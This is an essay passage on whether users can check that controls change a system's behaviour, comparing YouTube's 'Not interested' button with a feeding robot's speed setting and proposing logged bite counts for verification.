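A control is useful only if it changes the system's behaviour and the user can check that it did. YouTube's "Not interested" button had little effect on recommendations, and users had difficulty telling whether it had worked. With FEAST's speed setting, a user can ask the robot to move the fork more slowly and see the change at the next bite.

This difference comes partly from the machines. A feeding robot's mistake is physical and usually visible at once, such as when it takes the cup away too early or stops the fork too far away. A feed's mistake is spread over hundreds of recommendations, any one of which could be there by chance. The robot's task is also narrower. YouTube weighs a user's request against its own views about echo chambers, whereas FEAST refuses changes mainly for safety and reports the refusal.

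With a chat assistant, unlike the other two systems, users can change a setting and get a new answer to the same question within seconds, as the dashboard's participants did. A robot cannot give the same bite twice, and testing a movement with a fork near someone's face carries some risk. Nanavati and colleagues' robot partly made up for this by letting users try a new movement straight after changing it.

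Some of a robot's settings, however, resemble a feed's. Suppose a user asks a feeding robot to choose fewer beans. The user can't tell from the next bite whether the request worked, because the robot might have chosen chicken anyway, and after twenty bites the user may not remember how many were beans. A count from FEAST's logs, such as "beans: 3 of the last 20 bites, 9 of the 20 before", would let the user check the change without counting.
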